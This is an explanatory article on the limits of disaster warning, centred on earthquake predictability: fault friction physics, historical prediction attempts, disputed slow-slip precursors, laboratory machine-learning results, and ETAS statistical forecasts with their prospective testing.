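The regional government, which was responsible for alerting the public, sent its message to mobile phones at 20:11, more than twelve hours after the red warning. By then water had been running through Paiporta and neighbouring towns for over an hour. Little rain had fallen there, so many people had no reason to expect a flood and had gone down to move their cars. The message advised them not to travel but didn't tell them to go upstairs. In the province, 229 people died, many of them in garages, in cars and on ground floors.

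The University of Valencia had the same forecasts and cancelled its classes for the day. A phone alert at noon would probably have helped the people of Paiporta more than an extra day of lead time or a rain forecast twice as accurate.

### Lead times compared

The lead times below are typical values, and individual events vary widely.

| Hazard | Usable lead time | Main bottleneck | Recent gain |
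|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale weather | 8–10 days | Errors in the initial conditions | AI models cut errors by 5–15% |
| Tropical cyclones | 3–5 days for the track, 1–2 for strength | Rapid intensification and data from the storm's core | About a day from AI |
| Tornadoes | About 10 minutes | Which storms will produce one | Over an hour's notice for an area, in trials |
| Flash floods | One to a few hours | Where the heaviest rain will fall, and reaching people at night | Storm-scale ensembles with fresh radar data |
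| Floods on large rivers | 5 days or more | Few gauges, and rain forecasts | Five-day forecasts as reliable as earlier same-day estimates |
| Tsunamis | Minutes nearby, hours across an ocean | Too few seafloor sensors | Forecast calculated in 0.2 seconds, in simulation |
| Volcanic eruptions | Hours to weeks, often none | Unknown pressure and rock strength underground | Alarms from repeated eruptions in Iceland |
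| Earthquakes under way | Seconds to about a minute | The alert can't precede the quake, and its final size is unclear at first | Phone alerts for much of the world |

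## Earthquakes: evidence from faults and laboratories

To warn people of an earthquake hours or days ahead, seismologists would have to calculate when a fault will fail or find a change that reliably comes before large quakes and rarely at other times. Whether they can do either depends on how faults begin to slip.

### Friction and the first metre

The plates of the Earth's crust move past each other at a few centimetres a year. Where friction locks a fault between them, the rock on both sides bends and stores energy like a spring. When one part of the fault slips, it shifts its load onto the neighbouring parts. The slip dies out if they hold, but if they give way in turn, the break can run along the fault at 2 or 3 km per second and release energy stored over centuries within a minute or two.

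Friction on a fault changes with the speed of sliding and with the history of the contact. *Interdependent effects of fluid injection parameters on triggered aseismic slip and seismicity* gives the law that many simulations use, which *Interdependent effects of fluid injection parameters on triggered aseismic slip and seismicity* traces to laboratory experiments:

f = f₀ + a ln(V/V₀) + b ln(V₀θ/Dc)

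dθ/dt = 1 − Vθ/Dc

Here f is the friction coefficient, the shear stress needed for sliding divided by the stress σ that clamps the fault shut (after subtracting the pressure of water in the rock). V is the sliding speed, and f₀ is the friction coefficient at a reference speed V₀. The state θ is roughly the average age of the tiny contact points between the two surfaces, and Dc is the distance the surfaces must slide to replace old contacts with new ones. The constants a and b come from laboratory tests and are typically around 0.01.

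While the fault is at rest, θ grows and the fault slowly strengthens. If sliding speeds up, friction first rises, in proportion to a, and then falls, in proportion to b, as fresh contacts replace the old ones. At a steady speed θ settles at Dc/V, which leaves

f = f₀ + (a − b) ln(V/V₀)

If a is larger than b, friction rises as the fault slides faster, so the fault creeps harmlessly. If b is larger, the fault weakens as it speeds up. With b − a = 0.003, a tenfold increase in speed lowers the friction coefficient by only 0.007, for example from 0.600 to 0.593.

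This weakening leads to an earthquake only if the slipping patch is large enough. As a patch of length L slips, the rock around it relaxes and pushes less hard, by about G/L for each metre of slip, where G is the rock's stiffness against shearing. Friction meanwhile falls by about σ(b − a) over the distance Dc. The slip can run away once friction falls faster than the push, and the two rates are equal when

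L = G·Dc/(σ(b − a))

Seismologists call this the nucleation length. The derivation goes back to the engineer James Rice in 1992, according to *Fault volume digital twin to reproduce the full slip spectrum* (2025). For an example, take G = 30 gigapascals, Dc = 10 micrometres, b − a = 0.003 and σ = 100 megapascals, a reasonable value 6 km down. Then

L = (3 × 10^10 × 10^(−5)) / (10^8 × 0.003) = 1 metre

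A fault 300 km long that is locked to a depth of 15 km has 4.5 billion square metres of locked surface, and an earthquake could start on almost any of them.

The nucleation length of one metre is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows Dc at depth. In *Foreshock-induced slip transients set mainshock nucleation timing*, Fryer, Garagash and colleagues (2026) give a Dc of 1 to 10 micrometres for bare rock in the laboratory but infer 0.3 to 3 mm from slow slip before several real earthquakes. With the other values unchanged, the larger Dc values give a nucleation length of 30 to 300 metres. The formula also fits small earthquakes poorly. *Transient evolution of permeability and friction in a slowly slipping fault* reports that the formula gave lengths of 0.5 to 37 metres for a fault that researchers had pressurised with water, but the small earthquakes nearby came from patches only 0.2 to 0.6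 metres in radius.

Theorists disagree about the formula as well. Viesca (2020), in *On the existence of a nucleation length for dynamic shear rupture*, analysed a different rule for θ, in which contacts change only while the surfaces slide. Under that rule, which Viesca considers more realistic, the nucleation length shrinks towards zero and there is no smallest possible earthquake. According to *Linear and nonlinear stability of rate-and-state faults* (2025), the usual calculation gives the size at which steady sliding becomes unstable, and the patch may have a different size when a fast rupture breaks out of it.

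### Slip that dies and slip that runs on

Fryer and colleagues filmed the start of slip. They pressed together two plates of acrylic glass, each about 40 cm long, and pushed one sideways until it jumped. Stress changes how acrylic transmits polarised light, so a camera taking a million frames a second could follow the tip of the spreading slip. The ten experiments produced 94 fast ruptures.

Three ruptures in one experiment began from nearly the same stress, but the slow phases before them lasted 0.6, 3.6 and 12.7 milliseconds. Each sequence began with a tiny foreshock that slipped between 0.7 and 1.9 micrometres, and larger foreshocks led to shorter slow phases. A difference of about a micrometre in the first slip came with a roughly twentyfold difference in the length of the slow phase.

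The team explains this by the energy available at the tip of the slipping patch. A foreshock pushes the tip outwards, but the push weakens as the patch grows, while the stress already stored along the fault contributes more. If the foreshock is too small, the patch stops growing before the stored stress can sustain it, and the slip ends. A somewhat larger foreshock carries the patch through a slow phase, after which it accelerates again. A large one turns straight into a fast rupture, with no slow phase to detect. All three outcomes occurred in the experiments.

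The team had a good reason to use acrylic, even though real faults are in rock. In many rock experiments, a slip can't die out partway because the nucleation length is as long as the whole sample. In acrylic, the nucleation length is shorter than the plates, so a slip can stop before it crosses them.

### What instruments would have to measure

To calculate when a fault will fail, seismologists would need the stress, the water pressure and the friction properties at each point where slip could start, and along every path it could take from there. To predict the day of failure, they would need to know both the stress and the strength of the fault to within about one part in two million. A large earthquake typically lowers the stress on its fault by about 3 megapascals. If that stress takes 300 years to build up, it rises by about 27 pascals a day. With a clamping stress of 100 megapascals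 and a friction coefficient of 0.6, the fault holds until the shear stress reaches 60 megapascals, which is about two million times the daily rise.

*Traces Of Laboratory Earthquake Nucleation In The Spectrum Of Ambient Noise* points out that nobody can regularly measure stress at the depths where quakes start. A borehole samples only one spot, and drilling disturbs the stress there. Engineers drilled through the San Andreas fault in California, about 3 km down, but the instruments they installed in the hole in 2008 soon failed.

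Detecting the first slow slip from the surface might be easier than measuring the stress, because it doesn't require knowing the fault's strength, but the signal weakens with distance. Suppose a patch 100 metres across slips by 1 mm at a depth of 10 km. The ground at a distance r moves by roughly the slip times the area of the patch, divided by 4πr². At the surface that is about 10 nanometres, a millionth of the error of a five-minute GPS position. A borehole strainmeter, which can detect a change in length of about one part in a billion, would have to be within roughly a kilometre of the patch to detect the slip.

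### Haicheng, Tangshan and Parkfield

Chinese officials evacuated many people before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck near Haicheng, in the north-east of the country, on the evening of 4 February 1975. Several hundred foreshocks had shaken the area in the days before, some strong enough to damage buildings. Kelin Wang and colleagues examined the records in 2006 and found that the government had issued no formal short-term prediction. Local officials had acted mainly on the foreshocks, and preparations varied from one county to the next. About 2,000 people died, but the evacuations almost certainly saved thousands.

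In July 1976 a larger earthquake destroyed the city of Tangshan, about 400 km away. It had no foreshocks. The authorities gave no official warning, and at least 240,000 people died.

Haicheng is therefore a real success, but it doesn't provide a method. Many large quakes have no noticeable foreshocks, and most bursts of small quakes lead to nothing larger. No known feature distinguishes a foreshock from an ordinary small quake before the main shock arrives, according to Owen (2023), in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*

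American seismologists set up a fairer test at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. The next seemed due in about 1988, and in 1985 the US Geological Survey estimated a 95 per cent chance that it would come before 1993. Researchers monitored the fault with seismometers, strainmeters and other instruments.

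The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the previous one. The forecast had been right about the place and the size, but the earthquake came eleven years after the latest date forecast. In 1934 and again in 1966, a magnitude 5 foreshock had come 17 minutes before the main shock. In 2004 there was no such foreshock, and the instruments recorded no clear change in the preceding hours or days.

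The Parkfield experiment is stronger evidence than most searches for precursors because the researchers chose the site and instruments before the earthquake. It doesn't rule out slow slip, because the strainmeters could have missed slip on a small patch more than a kilometre or so away.

### The dispute of the 1990s

In 1997, with the predicted Parkfield earthquake four years overdue, Robert Geller and three co-authors published *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* in *Science*. They noted that researchers had searched for precursors for more than a century and had found many candidates after the event, but none that reliably worked beforehand. They also argued that any small quake has some chance of growing into a large one, and that whether it does depends on fine details of the stress and strength throughout a large volume of rock, not just around the starting point. They concluded that no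 practical set of measurements could show in advance whether it would.

The seismologist Max Wyss replied that the failure of individual predictions does not make earthquakes completely unpredictable. According to the summary of his reply in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026), the process that generates earthquakes may still have some measurable predictability, which researchers should investigate.

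In 1999 the journal *Nature* ran a seven-week debate on whether reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was a realistic goal. According to Zhuang and Sornette, some contributors thought that decades of unsuccessful searches counted heavily against it. Others answered that the searches had been poorly funded, with few instruments near the faults and little understanding of how ruptures start. Several took a position in between, noting that earthquakes cluster on known faults and trigger one another, so their timing is neither regular nor fully random. They thought the useful question was how much of that timing anyone can predict.

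The physical part of Geller's argument is stronger than the historical part. The historical part weakens as instruments improve, because most of the searches it relies on could not have detected slip on a patch 100 metres wide. The physical part would hold even if seismologists could watch the first metre of slip, because a quake's final size depends on rock that the rupture hasn't reached yet. It does assume that much of the fault is close to failure at any given time. That may be wrong soon after a large quake, when the stress has dropped and takes decades or centuries to recover. But the long wait at Parkfield shows that this recovery is only a rough guide to when the next quake will happen.

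In 2006 Thomas Jordan defined the intrinsic predictability of a fault system as the degree to which its present state and history determine its future, regardless of what instruments can observe. This corresponds to the intrinsic limit in weather forecasting. Meteorologists estimate that limit with twin experiments, but nobody can do the same for faults because no earthquake model reproduces real faults well enough.

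### Whether large quakes start differently

In the cascade model, one small break sets off the next, and a quake's final size depends on what the rupture meets along the way. Large and small quakes should therefore begin alike. In the rival preslip model, a patch of the fault slips slowly before the quake, and a larger patch leads to a larger quake. Observers could then, in principle, estimate the coming quake's magnitude from the size of the patch.

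In *Frequent observations of identical onsets of large and small earthquakes* (2019), the seismologist Satoshi Ide tested whether a quake's first shaking reveals its eventual size. The catalogue covered about 100,000 quakes over 15 years off north-eastern Japan, according to *Earthquake similarities complicate the development of early warning systems*. Ide paired large quakes with small ones from the same area and compared the first shaking at ten nearby stations using cross-correlation, which, like the anomaly correlation for weather maps, equals 1 when two patterns match perfectly. Ide told the University of Tokyo that some large quakes began with exactly the same shaking as small ones, so the opening signal could not have revealed their size.

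Okuda and Ide (2018) had reported similar evidence in *Hierarchical rupture growth evidenced by the initial seismic waveforms*. They found that quakes of various sizes that recur in the same place, in the Naka region of eastern Japan, grew almost identically at first. They think that a small weak patch sits inside a larger one, and that subtle differences in conditions determine whether the small patch breaks alone or sets off the large one.

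Ordinary seismometers record very slow, large motions poorly, so they might miss what is special about the start of a great earthquake. Goldberg, Melgar and Bock (2019), in *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude*, therefore combined seismometers with satellite positioning, which does record such motions. In 14 medium to great earthquakes around Japan, the strength of the first waves still did not reliably predict the magnitude. However, *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, a review of warning methods, describes the results so far as inconclusive.

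If large and small earthquakes start in the same way, even a detector that caught every first slip couldn't tell which ones would grow large. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so there are roughly 100,000 of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 7. Issuing a warning at every start would therefore produce about 100,000 false alarms for each magnitude 7 earthquake.

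### Two hours of slow slip

The first seconds of shaking may still come too late to show a difference. A large quake might follow hours of slow slip that produces no shaking. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, of Université Côte d'Azur, reported evidence of this in *Science*.

They collected GPS positions, one every five minutes, for the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. The 3,026 records came from stations up to 500 km from the starting point. For each station, they calculated the movement g that slow slip at the starting point would cause there, and compared it with the measured movement u(t). Their combined signal was

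S(t) = Σ u(t)·g/s²

where s is the station's typical noise. The product u·g is positive when the station moves in the expected direction and negative when it moves in the opposite one. Dividing by s² gives quieter stations more weight. Random noise should largely cancel in the sum, while real slip should add up.

The sum fluctuated around zero for 46 hours and then rose over the last two. Its final average was 1.82 times the highest value of the preceding period. A steady slip equivalent to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake would explain a rise of this size. When the pair repeated the calculation for 100,000 random times, only 0.03 per cent gave a rise as high and as steady.

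Within days the geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard objected that the noise at different stations is not independent. Errors in the satellites' orbits or in the correction for the atmosphere can shift a whole network at once. If N stations have a typical error e, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the error of the average is

e √((1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N)

Japan supplied 355 records for the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. If their errors were independent, averaging the records would cut the noise to 5 per cent of the noise at one station. But a correlation of just 0.1 between the errors would leave it at 32 per cent, and adding more stations would hardly help. When Bradley and Hubbard subtracted the noise common to each network, the signal disappeared. They reported in July 2023 that they could also produce the same signal using only noise from distant stations.

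Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirmed that the subtraction removes the signal, but argued that it might also remove real slip. When they added an artificial slip signal to real noise from the previous day, the subtraction erased that too. The method can therefore fail, though it usually made the artificial signal clearer when they used noise from other periods.

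In their most informative test, the pair kept the noise from the actual hours and shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same earthquake. If the signal came from slip, this shuffling should destroy it. A good part of it survived. The median rise fell from 1.79 to 1.23, and 6.5 per cent of the shuffles produced a rise at least as large as the true arrangement did, which is much weaker evidence than 0.03 per cent. The pair acknowledged that common noise may account for a significant part of the signal. They also withdrew an earlier claim that an oscillation before the Tohoku earthquake was a possible precursor. However, adding newer earthquakes, for a total of 109, raised the ratio from 1.82 to 2.1, although the sum now dipped in the final minutes.

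Data from other instruments have not supported the proposed slip. Hirose, Kato and Kimura, in *Did Short‐Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku‐Oki Earthquake?*, applied a similar method to tiltmeters, which don't depend on satellites, and found no acceleration in the last two hours before the Tohoku earthquake. Any slow slip must have been smaller than the equivalent of magnitude 6.4. That limit is just above the average of 6.3 that Bletery and Nocquet's proposal requires, so it rules out unusually large slip before Tohoku but not slip of the proposed size.

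A signal recorded before an earthquake in Türkiye looked like a convincing precursor but was false. In *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 24 stations around the magnitude 7.8 earthquake of February 2023. They found what looked like slip that accelerated for several hours and reached the equivalent of magnitude 7.0. The rise was 3.67 times the earlier maximum, and none of 192 imaginary earthquakes at other times produced a comparable signal. The signal was largest when the team placed the source at the earthquake's true starting point, and it remained after they subtracted common noise. But the earthquake struck at 1:17 a.m. universal time, shortly after midnight, when standard processing can leave a jump because it calculates each day's positions separately. When the team processed the two days as one continuous record,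 the signal disappeared.

This weakens Bletery and Nocquet's case, though they also cite the match with the true location as evidence. It doesn't refute them, since only a few of their quakes struck so soon after midnight. Noise currently seems the more likely explanation for most of the two-hour signal. Even if the slip is real, they could detect it only by combining data from dozens of quakes, and they don't think it can yet be detected for a single quake. A warning would need instruments with much less noise or, as the Stanford geophysicist Paul Segall told Owen, precise ones very near the source.

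Slow slip seems to precede some earthquakes. In 2016 a magnitude 3.7 quake in Alaska followed 12 hours of intensifying foreshocks and then a 22-second signal of accelerating slip, according to the Alaska Earthquake Center. Fryer and colleagues list larger earthquakes with apparent run-ups, which began anywhere from half an hour beforehand (China, 2021) to about 270 days beforehand (Chile, 2014). They caution that estimates of the slip are indirect and that some cases are disputed. Before other earthquakes, observers have found no precursor. *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization* suggests that this variety may come from the complexity of the faults themselves, if gaps in monitoring don't explain it. A precursor that varies this much would be hard to use even with better sensors.

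### Earthquakes in the laboratory

In the laboratory, by contrast, computers can predict small artificial earthquakes well. In 2017 Bertrand Rouet-Leduc and colleagues used recordings from an experiment in which a machine drove a block at a steady speed between two squeezed layers of tiny glass beads, which stood in for the crushed rock in a fault. The block repeatedly stuck and slipped while a sensor recorded the faint sound of the beads.

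The researchers cut the recording into short windows and described each by about a hundred statistics, such as how much the sound varied. They then trained a random forest, a program that averages the answers of many decision trees, to estimate the time left until the next slip. It used only the current window and had no information about when the last slip had occurred. They scored it by

R² = 1 − Σ(t − p)²/Σ(t − m)²

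where t is the true time left, p is the predicted time and m is the average of all the true times. The program reached 0.89 on data it had not seen. Its typical error was therefore about a third of the error from always guessing the average. The best clue was the variance of the sound, which grew as failure approached. Researchers had previously taken much of this sound for noise.

Neural networks and other programs have since done similar work. In 2019, more than 4,500 teams entered a public competition to predict the time to failure in a related experiment. But *Laboratory earthquake forecasting*, which reports on the competition, notes that the seismic precursors common in laboratories do not appear reliably in the Earth.

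So far, researchers have come closest to predicting the movement of a natural fault by studying slow slip. Deep on the Cascadia fault, the plates slide past each other for a few weeks roughly every 14 months, too gently for anyone to feel. In 2019 Rouet-Leduc and two co-authors trained a program on continuous seismic recordings from Vancouver Island, and it could estimate how fast the ground was moving at GPS stations. A year later Claudia Hulbert and colleagues reported that the seismic energy from the fault grew for about three months before slow slip events, and that this growth gave some indication of their timing.

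These events are much easier to learn from than earthquakes. They recur often enough for instruments to have recorded more than a dozen, and each one lasts for weeks and moves a large area. A damaging earthquake may strike the same stretch of fault once in several centuries, so a program has at most one example of the run-up, and usually none. Training a program on other faults would only work if all faults gave similar signs, which the field evidence contradicts.

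The experiments also avoid the problem of predicting an earthquake's size. In most of them the whole sample slips each time, so predicting when it will fail amounts to predicting the earthquake. On a real fault, detecting a failing patch would not show whether the rupture would stop after ten metres or continue for 300 km. Laboratory sensors sit centimetres from the slipping surface, while seismometers above a natural fault record its signals through kilometres of rock, mixed with noise from traffic, wind and ocean waves. Even in the laboratory, precursors do not always appear. *Origin of the Co‐Seismic Variations of Elastic Properties in the Crust* reports no clear change in the speed of sound through rock before slip, although earlier experiments had found one. It suggests that the slip may have begun on too small a patch to affect the surrounding rock.

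Some researchers have looked in natural recordings for patterns seen in the laboratory. *Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) found features in the background seismic noise before the Tohoku earthquake and the 2010 Maule earthquake in Chile that resemble those before laboratory slips. The paper does not claim to have found a signal that could be used for real predictions, and the search took place after the earthquakes. To test the idea, researchers would have to define the pattern in advance and count how often it appears without an earthquake following.

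Simulations could supply some of the missing examples. In 2021 Kun Wang and colleagues trained a neural network mostly on a computer model of a laboratory fault, then adjusted it with a small amount of real data. The network then predicted slip in experiments that were not in its training data. A simulation of a natural fault would need the right values for friction, water pressure and stress at depth, and seismologists would have few large quakes to check and correct it against.

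## Earthquakes: what statistical forecasts can say

Nobody can measure a fault well enough to calculate when it will fail, but seismologists have good records of past earthquakes. Earthquakes cluster in time and space, so these records help forecast future ones. The standard model for these forecasts is ETAS ("epidemic-type aftershock sequence"), which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that agencies in California, Italy, New Zealand, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for their public forecasts.

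### How one earthquake raises the odds of others

In ETAS, any earthquake can trigger others, much as a person with flu can infect others. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ A e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) g(t − tᵢ)

The background rate μ covers quakes that the slow movement of the plates causes without a trigger. The sum runs over every past quake, with time tᵢ and magnitude mᵢ, and m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the list. The term A e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) is the average number of aftershocks that a quake triggers directly, which grows steeply with its magnitude. The function g spreads those aftershocks over time:

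g(t) = ((p − 1)/c) (1 + t/c)^(−p)

This is the Omori-Utsu law. The Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found in 1894 that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock. The constant c is usually well under a day, and p is a little above 1. With p = 1.1, the rate after ten days is about 8 per cent of the rate after one day. Most publicly used versions also include a factor that falls with distance.

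For magnitudes, ETAS uses the Gutenberg-Richter law, under which the share of quakes with magnitude m or more is

10^(−b(m − m₀))

The constant b is close to 1, so quakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. ETAS draws every new quake's magnitude at random from this distribution, regardless of earlier quakes.

The branching ratio ρ is the average number of aftershocks that a quake triggers directly, taken over quakes of all magnitudes:

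ρ = Aβ/(β − α), where β = b ln 10 ≈ 2.3

If ρ is below 1, every sequence eventually dies out and the long-term rate of quakes is μ/(1 − ρ). For example, if m₀ = 3, A = 0.175 and α = 1.8, then ρ is 0.8, so four out of five quakes are aftershocks of an earlier one. A magnitude 3 quake directly triggers 0.175 others on average, and a magnitude 6 quake about 39. Each of those 39 has roughly a one in a thousand chance of reaching magnitude 6, so the chance that the magnitude 6 quake directly triggers one at least as large is about 4 per cent.

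If an earthquake triggers a larger one, seismologists relabel the first quake a foreshock. Zhuang and Sornette argue that most foreshocks are just ordinary quakes that happened to trigger a larger one. Some researchers have reported foreshock activity that the ETAS model does not reproduce. Zhuang and Sornette attribute much of the discrepancy to how those researchers fitted the model and to small quakes missing from the records.

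Stockman and colleagues also point out a more basic flaw in ETAS. In the model, a quake can only raise the rate of later ones, but a real quake also releases stress and can make some nearby faults less likely to slip.

### A hundredfold increase to one per cent

Suppose a region has a one in 10,000 chance of a damaging earthquake on an ordinary day, or about one such earthquake every 27 years. If a moderate shock then raises the chance a hundredfold, the chance for the next day is still only 1 per cent. Seismologists call the factor by which the chance rises the probability gain, and a gain of 100 is large.

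If a mayor evacuated the city every time this happened, 99 of 100 evacuations would turn out to be unnecessary. If a damaging quake kills one resident in a thousand, staying at home for the day carries a one in 100,000 risk of death. That is less than half the average daily risk of dying from any cause in a rich country. It would also be unclear when to end the evacuation, because after ten days the probability gain would have fallen but would still be about nine.

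Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on what it costs. If it costs C and would prevent a loss L when a quake comes, it pays on average when the probability p satisfies

C < pL

When the forecast probability is 1 per cent, a precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than a hundredth of what it would save. Evacuating a city will rarely meet that standard, but a hospital can check its generators and postpone operations that aren't urgent, and a fire brigade can park its engines outside. People in the weakest houses, who may face ten times the average risk, might sensibly sleep elsewhere for a few nights. An insurer, which spreads its risk over many regions and years, can use the probability directly and should charge about a hundred times the usual price for a day of new cover.

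Turning such a forecast into a yes-or-no prediction loses most of this information. In *EPBench* (2025), a benchmark for short-term earthquake prediction, about 90 per cent of the alarms based on ETAS were false. Neural networks raised fewer false alarms but predicted few of the quakes. That false-alarm rate makes ETAS unsuitable for triggering evacuations, but it doesn't show that its probabilities are wrong. Anyone who sounds an alarm whenever the chance of a quake passes 10 per cent should expect most alarms to be false, even if the probabilities are correct.

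### How much there is to predict

Zhuang and Sornette propose a way to measure predictability itself, separately from the usefulness of any forecast. They start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has 0.81 bits, so 0.19 bits of it are predictable. For earthquakes, the fully random case is a Poisson process, in which a quake is equally likely at every moment. Predictability is the gap in entropy between a Poisson process and the true process with the same average rate. If the true rate λ varies around its mean m, the information gained per unit of time is

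G = E[λ ln(λ/m)]

where E stands for the long-run average. In a Poisson process λ always equals m, so G is zero.

Suppose that in the example region the daily chance of a damaging quake is 1 per cent on one day in a hundred and one in 10,000 on all the others. In 10,000 days there will be about two damaging quakes, one on the 100 dangerous days and one on the 9,900 quiet ones. G is then 0.00032 per day. Dividing by the mean rate of 0.0002 quakes per day gives 1.6 per quake, so on days when quakes strike, a perfect forecast would typically give a probability about five times (e^1.6) as high as a constant-rate forecast would. Half of all damaging quakes would strike on the 1 per cent of days that are dangerous, but an alarm on those days would be false 99 times out of 100.

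Nobody can calculate the full gap for real earthquakes, because the true process is unknown. Zhuang and Sornette suggest an indirect check. If a model forecasts real quakes better than the artificial ones it generates, real seismicity must be more orderly than the model's. They think this may be true of ETAS, because real quakes follow faults and long-lasting patterns of stress that simple versions leave out.

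### Time and place, but hardly size

According to Zhuang and Sornette, seismologists can predict almost nothing about earthquakes except their timing and location. Aftershocks account for most of the predictability in timing, and the concentration of quakes along known faults adds a good deal of predictability in location. Researchers have established little about magnitude beyond the Gutenberg-Richter law and an upper limit set by the size of the faults. A forecaster can say that a town will probably have several more magnitude 4 quakes this week, but the chance that any given one grows to magnitude 7 stays at about one in a thousand.

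Several groups have looked for a link between a quake's magnitude and the magnitudes of earlier quakes, but gaps in the records can produce a false one. The shaking after a large quake hides many small ones, so the recorded quakes are larger than average and big quakes seem to follow big quakes. In 2023 Petrillo and Zhuang found a link in an Italian sequence only when they included quakes too small for the network to record completely. Zhan and colleagues applied a neural network to Californian records in 2026 and found no significant link. Berman and colleagues, who also used a neural network, did find one in *Earthquake magnitudes depend on seismic history* (2024).

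Versions of ETAS that include a link have also done better than the standard one in some forecasting tests. Zhuang and Sornette disagree about whether those tests treated the missing quakes strictly enough, but both think a strong, practically useful link is unlikely and a subtle one is still possible. Sornette and others also suspect that some great earthquakes are "dragon-kings", outliers that grow by a different process from ordinary quakes and may be easier to foresee. The evidence from Haicheng and Tangshan is only suggestive, and no one has yet tested the idea on future quakes.

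Better statistics can extract more from the list of past quakes, but only up to the information the list contains. To raise that ceiling, seismologists need a new kind of observation. If X is the coming seismicity and W is everything known beforehand, the predictable part is

I(W; X) = H(X) − H(X | W)

where H(X | W) is the uncertainty that remains once W is known. A new measurement helps only if it lowers this remainder further.

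Even a fairly unreliable signal could greatly improve forecasts. If a sensor responded before half of all damaging quakes and otherwise on one day in a thousand, its signal on an ordinary day in the example region would raise the chance of a damaging quake from one in 10,000 to about 5 per cent. On a day when ETAS already gives 1 per cent, the signal would raise it to more than 80 per cent, provided that moderate shocks don't also set off the sensor. Evacuation would then make sense. Slow slip before large quakes might supply such a signal, if it exists and instruments can detect it. So far no proposed precursor has shown consistent skill in proper tests.

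### Forecasts of quakes that had not happened yet

A model that fits past earthquakes may fail on new ones, because its designers could adjust it until it fitted. Researchers can partly address this by calibrating the model on data up to a certain date and scoring it on later earthquakes that have already occurred, which *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) calls pseudo-prospective testing. In the strictest test, called prospective testing, they fix the model first and score it on earthquakes that happen afterwards.

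The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group, has run prospective tests of earthquake forecasts since 2007. It has had centres in California, Japan, Italy, New Zealand and China and has hosted more than 440 models, according to the Statewide California Earthquake Center (SCEC, 2024). *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how research groups gave their code to the Californian centre, which ran it without them. Every midnight, each program calculated the expected number of earthquakes at each magnitude over the next 24 hours for every 0.1-degree square.

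In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (August 2026), Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compared 51,625 forecasts from 27 models with 597 quakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between 2007 and 2018. About 95 per cent of the models were statistically consistent with the number of quakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95 per cent with their magnitudes.

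The first of these figures depends on a reasonable but lenient test. When Bayona and colleagues assumed that earthquake counts vary as in a Poisson process, only two of the 21 models in the main group passed. Twenty passed once the test allowed for the much wider variation that clustering causes. By a simpler measure, nine of the 21 came within 20 per cent of the true total.

All the models underestimated the number of earthquakes on the days when the four largest bursts of activity began, including the burst that began with the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake in April 2010. These models give a large earthquake a low probability unless the area is already active. In three of the four cases, more than 80 per cent of the models matched the daily counts over the following two weeks. After El Mayor-Cucapah, the models kept underestimating the counts for the first two days.

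Bayona and colleagues also compared the daily forecasts with a fixed map of earthquake rates. From October 2016 to August 2018, a fairly quiet period, the best models gained about 1.9 units of information over the map for each square where a quake struck. If the units are natural logarithms, as in the formula for G, this is roughly a sevenfold increase in probability. In the period that included the El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake, the gain was 5.85, or several hundredfold, because aftershocks are much easier to forecast than first shocks. During a 2012 swarm (a burst of quakes with no dominant main shock), the gain was not statistically significant.

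Larger quakes are too rare for a strong test of the forecasts. The supplementary material by Bayona and colleagues compares forecasts of quakes of magnitude 4.95 and above over two periods that contained only seven and six such quakes. Ten years of daily forecasts therefore provide almost no evidence about forecasts of quakes large enough to destroy cities.

Prospective testing has also shown that some models' improvements do not carry over to new earthquakes. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) evaluated models that combined several kinds of data and had outperformed the benchmark on past earthquakes. They did not outperform it on new earthquakes from 2011 to 2020.

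Knowledge of faults seems to help. UCERF3-ETAS combines ETAS with a model of how Californian faults reload after they slip. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) found that the combined model gained information over the older CSEP models in most periods, though during swarms it did not outperform all of them. But the test was only pseudo-prospective, so the model's developers could have known about the earthquakes.

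### Neural networks against ETAS

Neural networks could in principle find patterns that ETAS's few parameters can't represent, but early reports of success relied on weak comparisons. Stockman and colleagues examined a popular benchmark of Japanese quakes and found that it left out the months around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as "outliers". The benchmark also alternated training and test periods, so a network could learn from aftershocks and then "forecast" the quakes that had triggered them. Nobody had compared the networks with a full version of ETAS.

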